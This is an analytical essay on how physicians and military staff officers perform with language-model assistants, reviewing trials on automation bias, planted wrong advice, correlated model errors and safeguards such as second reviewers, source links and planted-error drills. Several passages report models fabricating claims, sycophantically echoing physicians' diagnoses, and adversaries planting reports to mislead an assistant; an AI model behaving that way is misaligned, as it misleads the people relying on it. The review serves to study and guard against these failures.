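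According to the study's summary, the system matched the humans with a score of 8 out of 10, but three of the four analysts scored 10 and only the fourth scored 8. The system finished in 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts, when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also wrote the short justification an analyst would need to check each answer, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. Ten questions are too few to rank anybody, and the analysts never worked with the system, so the study doesn't measure how they would perform together. It does show that much of the time saved can disappear once the assistant has to write answers that people can check.

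### Physicians alone, models alone and pairs

The physician trials compare the person, the model and the pair on the same cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the two groups nearly the same scores. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored much higher than either group.

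The same team then tested physicians on questions without a single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by accident. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 improved the scores of 92 physicians and added about two minutes to each case. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so part of the gain may have come from longer answers.

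One explanation for the first result was that physicians did not know how to get good answers from a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a modified version of GPT-4. It analyzed each case, showed where its view agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticized both views. On the same cases as the first trial, 70 physicians clearly improved, whether the model gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

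In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 92 physicians | 36% | 43% | 44% |
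| Diagnosis with the redesigned chatbot, 70 physicians | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions, 46 physicians | 71% | 83% | about 87% |

(The last figure comes from adding up the published counts of right and wrong advice.) Physicians using the model did better than physicians alone in all four trials, though the difference in the first was small enough to be chance. They never scored higher than the model alone, although the two scores were too close to tell apart in the treatment and redesigned-chatbot trials.

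In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to 101 American physicians working on real requests for specialist advice. The physicians did better with it than without it but still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions, and adding these to their answers would have put the combination ahead of both the physicians and the models. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case.

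Broader reviews report similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with a model do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects vary and the studies carry a substantial risk of bias, including journals' tendency to publish successes. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with AI improved results where people alone did better than the model.

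### Why the pair falls short of the model

Whether a pair beats its own assistant depends on the cases in which the two disagree. Let $d$ be the number of cases that only the person gets right at first, and $a$ the number that only the model gets right. The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice with probability $k$, and accepts right advice with probability $s$. The pair will do better than the model alone only if

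$$d\,k > a\,(1-s).$$

The left side counts the model's errors that the person corrects, and the right side counts the good advice that the person turns down.

Chanda and colleagues' data cover 736 decisions. Only the physician was right in 48 of them, and only the model in 171. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) and accepted the model's advice in 110 of the 171 (64%). They therefore got 31 cases right that the model got wrong, but missed 61 that the model got right. Even if they had rejected all the wrong advice, they would have needed to accept 72% of the right advice to match the model.

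These physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and only 23 right answers to wrong ones. The pair still fell short because the model was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, and someone who is right in so few disagreements adds little by contesting the model's answers.

Officers may be right in more of their disagreements with an assistant than the physicians in these trials were, because the physicians mostly had only the same written case as the model. A staff assistant reads the reports it has been given, while an officer may also know from a telephone call that a battalion is exhausted, or from a visit that a road floods. If officers were right in half of the disagreements and behaved as these physicians did, the officer and assistant together would outperform the assistant alone. In the 1985 air-defense experiment, novices identifying aircraft also added most when they had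 a clue that the computer lacked.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. A headquarters might accept 30 more small planning mistakes to prevent one strike on a school, so a pair with a lower average score could be the better choice for targeting. Comparing pairs for that job also requires figures for how often people catch the worst errors.

### Wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of how physicians perform when a model is wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All of them had received 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to question their output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

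Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received planted errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect its performance on the other three, the second group must have been about 29 points worse at naming the diagnosis in the cases with errors.

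Part of that gap may reflect the benefit of sound advice rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who ignored a planted error and did as well as usual would still have scored below a colleague helped by correct advice. The trial shows that the accuracy of the advice matters a great deal even to people who have learned to doubt it. But it had no group working without a model, so it cannot show how much worse the errors made physicians perform than they would have unaided.

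Chanda and colleagues had the physicians' first answers, so they could see when physicians changed right answers to wrong ones. When physicians judged that none of the model's sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. They accepted right advice 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time when they did not.

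Links to sources are a standard remedy for fabrication, and Kim and colleagues had found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it supplied sources. The two results are compatible because a source helps when the reader sees that it does not support the claim, but makes matters worse when a related passage appears to support it. With only 48 cases, the size of the effect is uncertain. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may also have been more likely to see support in the source, so the source may not have caused all of the change.

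In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the model's opinion and fell in 12. When physicians typed in their own diagnoses first, the model's supposedly independent list contained all of them in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The sample was only 58 cases, chosen after the trial, but the pattern is what one would expect from sycophancy, a fault that no air-defense display could have had. Some propose that staff officers form their own view before consulting an assistant, but officers who then put that view in the prompt would lose part of the benefit.

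Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which physicians saw real patients, some after a chatbot had prepared an assessment. A program could hardly distinguish the notes physicians wrote after a chatbot assessment from their other notes, and the two sets did not differ in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The physicians evidently did not copy the assessments into their notes, but they may have ignored them altogether, in which case the trial shows little about people who do rely on a model.

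### Whether experience and training protect

Experience partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

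| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred in most of those cases. The suggestions were bare categories, like a label on a track, and misled readers without fluent prose. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, found a stronger protective effect of seniority, but the small sample makes that estimate shaky.

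Trials that measured the overall benefit of a model have found little difference by experience. In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, senior physicians and those still in training gained about equally little from GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues found no significant effect of years in practice. Seniority may make people better at resisting bad advice but slower to take good advice, and the two effects would cancel in an average. An article in Medical Economics supports the idea that senior people are slower to take good advice. It reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

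None of these trials isolated the effect of AI training. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had it, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from bad advice, but not how untrained physicians would have done. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which models helped physicians more when combined with such training or with a structured way of working. Training may therefore help people gain more from good advice while leaving much of their exposure to bad advice. The cadets' results are the best evidence that training also reduces that exposure, but the cadets differed from the civilians in skill, nationality and military schooling as well as in knowledge of AI.

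A command could test how the course affects officers' use of an assistant's advice. It could randomly assign half of a class to take the course first, then show both halves the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The other half could take the course after the test.

### Physicians as stand-ins for staff officers

Researchers can score the medical cases because experts agree on the answers. The models therefore outperformed physicians on the kind of question that suits models best. A staff officer judging where an enemy brigade will go next has no panel of specialists to consult, and these trials do not show that a model alone would beat an experienced officer at that judgment.

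The trials also contained far more errors than an officer would meet in a day's work. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammograms came with bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good summaries in a row may be less ready for a bad one than a physician who has just caught two mistakes in an hour. The trials could therefore understate how often officers would accept a rare error.

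Most trials lasted a single session, which is too short to measure lost skill. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists who worked with an AI aid became less skilled at the task, much as Patriot operators lost skills they seldom practiced. Physicians do not usually face someone trying to fool the model, but an enemy who learned which reports an assistant favors could plant such reports, which would concentrate errors in the decisions that mattered most.

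The largest gap is still the absence of serving officers from these studies. Price and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with experienced participants and more realistic scenarios. The Brazilian team has a protocol ready in which its analysts, who have already written target reports without the assistant, would write the same kind of report with it. The team plans to measure the analysts' workload and ask how usable and trustworthy they find the assistant. Its published plan does not include planted errors, so the study could show that the analysts like the assistant but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

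## Which safeguards carry over

To guard against an aid's mistakes, research on supervisory control recommends that operators judge a track before they see its label, keep the raw data within reach, have a second person look, practice on cases the aid gets wrong, and follow doctrine on when to use it. All of these safeguards can work with a language-model staff assistant, but most take far longer. A crew can compare a label with an altitude in seconds, while an officer may need an hour to compare a summary with its sources.

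### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The usual version hides the recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who dislike effortful thinking.

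The closest experiment with written plans is Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, and another had to say how changing a key step would alter the result. A third had to do both, and a fourth neither.

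The group that looked for assumptions over-relied least. The difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant, but the difference from the group with no questions could have been due to chance. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so officers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a safeguard. GPT-4o also wrote the questions about assumptions, which saves time, but a model that overlooked an assumption in its plan may overlook it again in its questions.

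Ghosh and colleagues asked their questions after participants had seen the AI's work, so the experiment does not test judging first. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that military planners think a problem through before putting it to a model. This takes little time when the request is for a decision. An officer about to ask which river crossing the assistant would choose can first write down a choice and the reasons in a few minutes. The officer should leave the note out of the prompt, because the model may otherwise repeat it, as the redesigned medical chatbot often did with physicians' diagnoses.

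Judging before seeing the machine's output takes much longer when that output is a summary, because the officer has to read the reports first. Reading forty one-page reports at two minutes a page takes 80 minutes. A staff could do this for one file in ten, which adds an average of eight minutes per file, and compare the officer's notes with the summary. This wouldn't protect the other nine files, but it would show how often the summaries leave out something important. If the true rate were one in five, 50 such comparisons would estimate it to within about 11 percentage points.

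### Keeping the sources within reach

For a staff assistant, the equivalent of the altitude readout is a link from each claim to the passage it cites. Links make some fabrications easy to catch, since the reader can open the passage and see that it doesn't support the claim. They don't help with omissions, and they can lead readers to wrong answers, as happened with the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

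When there isn't time to check every claim in a summary, it makes more sense to check the claims on which the decision depends than to pick some at random. If a one-page summary makes 20 claims, one of them false, and each takes a minute to check, then checking them all takes 20 minutes, and an officer who checks five at random has only a one-in-four chance of checking the false one. The plan to board the Chinese ship depended on one claim, that its cargo was nuclear-related. A rule that the analyst must quote the passage supporting such a claim, and that a second person must read it, would have taken minutes to follow.

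The amount of evidence on the screen may also matter. *AI Watchdog* reviews a study in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, and less still when shown the complete solution. In another, people could check and steer a data analysis more easily when the software broke it into editable subgoals and assumptions. Neither study involved intelligence reports, but both suggest showing the full passage next to a claim instead of a short extract.

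### A second person and a second model

Navy sailors check a track by identifying it themselves. The equivalent check for a report is to have a second analyst read the sources. An analyst who reads only the finished report can judge only whether it is plausible, and the report on the Chinese ship was plausible. Reading the sources again takes much of the time the assistant saved, so staffs will be tempted to give the job to another model.

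Comparing one model's answer with another's is a weaker check than it looks because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On a second set, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

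Suppose, for example, that two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, each model also misses half of the questions the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 81 | 85 |
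| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3 | 3 |
| The models disagree | 18.7 | 12 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Even when two models share errors, accepting only the answers they agree on lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.4%, so a second model is a useful filter that takes little effort to run. But an officer who expected independent errors would underestimate the risk of error in an agreed answer by a factor of about eight. The filter is also useless when both models read the same misleading document.

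Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. When models graded other models, they underrated more accurate ones and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the same company, because they marked any mistake they shared as right. A staff that checks a new model with an older, less accurate one will therefore see some of the new model's correct answers marked as errors.

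Forecasts are closer to what a commander asks for. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correction for test questions that share a prompt also applies to correlated forecasts, so three forecasts at 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, and three human forecasts at 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

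This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, that counts as a shared error. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions. But the three models did share a bias, overestimating the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A staff that asked all three whether the enemy would cross the river would probably get three estimates that were too high.

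Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less than asking different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on four sets of questions that required estimating quantities. The errors of two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models. At a correlation of 0.9, combining any number of runs gives no more information than about 1.1 independent answers.

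A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't show which one. A staff would do better to send questions on which the models disagree to a person. If it wants a vote, it should choose models for their variety as well as their accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a group averaging 81%, mostly GPT models, shared one mistake.

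### Practice on the assistant's failures

Patriot trainees now learn to question a label, and Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "break models in training" before using them in operations. They argue that planners can't appreciate a model's limits until they have seen it fail. For a staff assistant, the exercises would include a fabricated cargo, a summary that omits the one dissenting report, and a leading question that the model answers by agreeing.

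Everyday use is a poor substitute for this practice. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people more familiar with generative AI had about 30% lower odds of changing their first assessment of the AI's work, though they may have been right more often the first time. Formal training has worked better, but the cadets who resisted wrong advice differed from the civilians in other ways, and 20 hours of instruction did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan.

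Staffs could copy a method from airport screening, where software occasionally inserts the image of a fake weapon into an X-ray of a real bag. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they find. An assistant could likewise produce a deliberately faulty summary once in every 50. An officer who reads 20 a day would see about two a week, and the staff would learn what share of the errors it catches. Unlike a fake weapon image, a planted false report could be forwarded and acted on before anyone revealed it, so the software would have to block the officer from sending it and reveal the error at once.

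The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models means any set of exercises will go out of date quickly. A staff can limit the work of updating them by keeping a library of difficult source files, running the files through each new model, and basing exercises on its mistakes.

### Marks and logs

If each model-written passage carried a mark, readers would know that a machine had produced it, as Patriot crews always knew with their system's output. Software can add the marks without taking any of the officer's time, but they are lost if someone retypes the text. A mark could also make readers warier of good and bad passages alike, much as the West Point cadets trusted an aid more when the instructions called it well tested, whether or not its advice was right.

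Prompt logs let an investigator reconstruct an error afterward, but they cannot stop it from happening. In the ship case, a log would show whether the analyst asked what the cargo was or asked whether it was nuclear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such logs for systems that help choose targets. Logging, too, would take officers almost no time, but the logs would hold classified material and need protection. Officers who expect an inspector to read their prompts may also stop asking the assistant awkward questions.

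### The rules on using it

The oldest safeguard on the list is doctrine that tells people when to use the aid. For staff assistants, the Pentagon has principles but few procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department's strategy documents say that AI supports personnel and decisions remain with military leaders. Schuler adds that the department's principles require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Neither the documents nor the principles specify whether an analyst should open the sources before circulating a report. CNN's report on the Chinese ship also found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

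Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending it. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, operators to review every such target at each stage, and lawyers to review the software as a means of warfare.

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act sets up the Cross-Functional Team for Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight to develop a standard way of assessing models. A standard assessment could reveal which models fabricate most, but the ship error also passed through an analyst, a standard format and a distribution list, which a test of the model alone would not cover. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime.

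Congress may go further in the fiscal 2027 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The draft would require that operators can supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Most of these requirements suit machines that take actions, which an operator can abort, better than models that write summaries. The records and the repository would transfer best, and the repository should include near misses like the ship case.

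None of this was law by mid-October. The House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's was still the committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong protections in the final act.

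The Pentagon's recent changes mostly don't address how an officer should check an AI system's answer. Procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect in September (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). They show that the department can write rules for AI output, but they apply to software, not intelligence reports. An October memo to procurement officials governs what the department buys and supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

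The office responsible for much of this has been short-staffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found only three of ten responsible-AI posts filled in February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The plan's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other priorities had interfered, including guidance on generative AI, which is relevant to staff assistants.

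In November, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered a rebrand. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the office to tell the public as much as its predecessor had.

### Whether review survives wartime tempo

Every safeguard that relies on a person takes time, and people disagree about whether a military staff will take that time in war. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which uses a fictional story to explain real systems, argues that people cannot process data as fast as militaries demand, so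 militaries rely more on AI and risk deadly mistakes. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, treats delay as the greater danger.

Arithmetic supports the critics if the number of targets is fixed. If software sends 1,000 targets a day to 12 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, they have less than six minutes for each. The kind of reading that saved the Chinese ship might take half an hour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' rule requires a review at every stage, so with three stages each review would get less than two minutes. Reviewers could still follow a rule that every target needs a review, but they could no longer review carefully.

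Much staff work is not urgent, however. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours, where staff would need 200. Those figures are an official's illustration, not a measurement, but even if checking the draft took another 50 hours, staff would save almost three-quarters of the time.

Even in targeting, the enemy sets only some of the deadlines. A moving launcher may be gone in minutes, but the school in Minab stood on a site that had been in American databases for years. Staffs can review fixed sites before a war starts and refuse to strike any whose review is out of date. A commander can also limit the number of targets to what the staff can review properly.

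A safeguard has to hold up under a hurried order, and the Patriot units' second look did not in 2003. For a language-model staff assistant, the equivalent would be software that blocks the release of a target or an intelligence report until a second person has opened the sources, and that records any exception under the name of the officer who allowed it.
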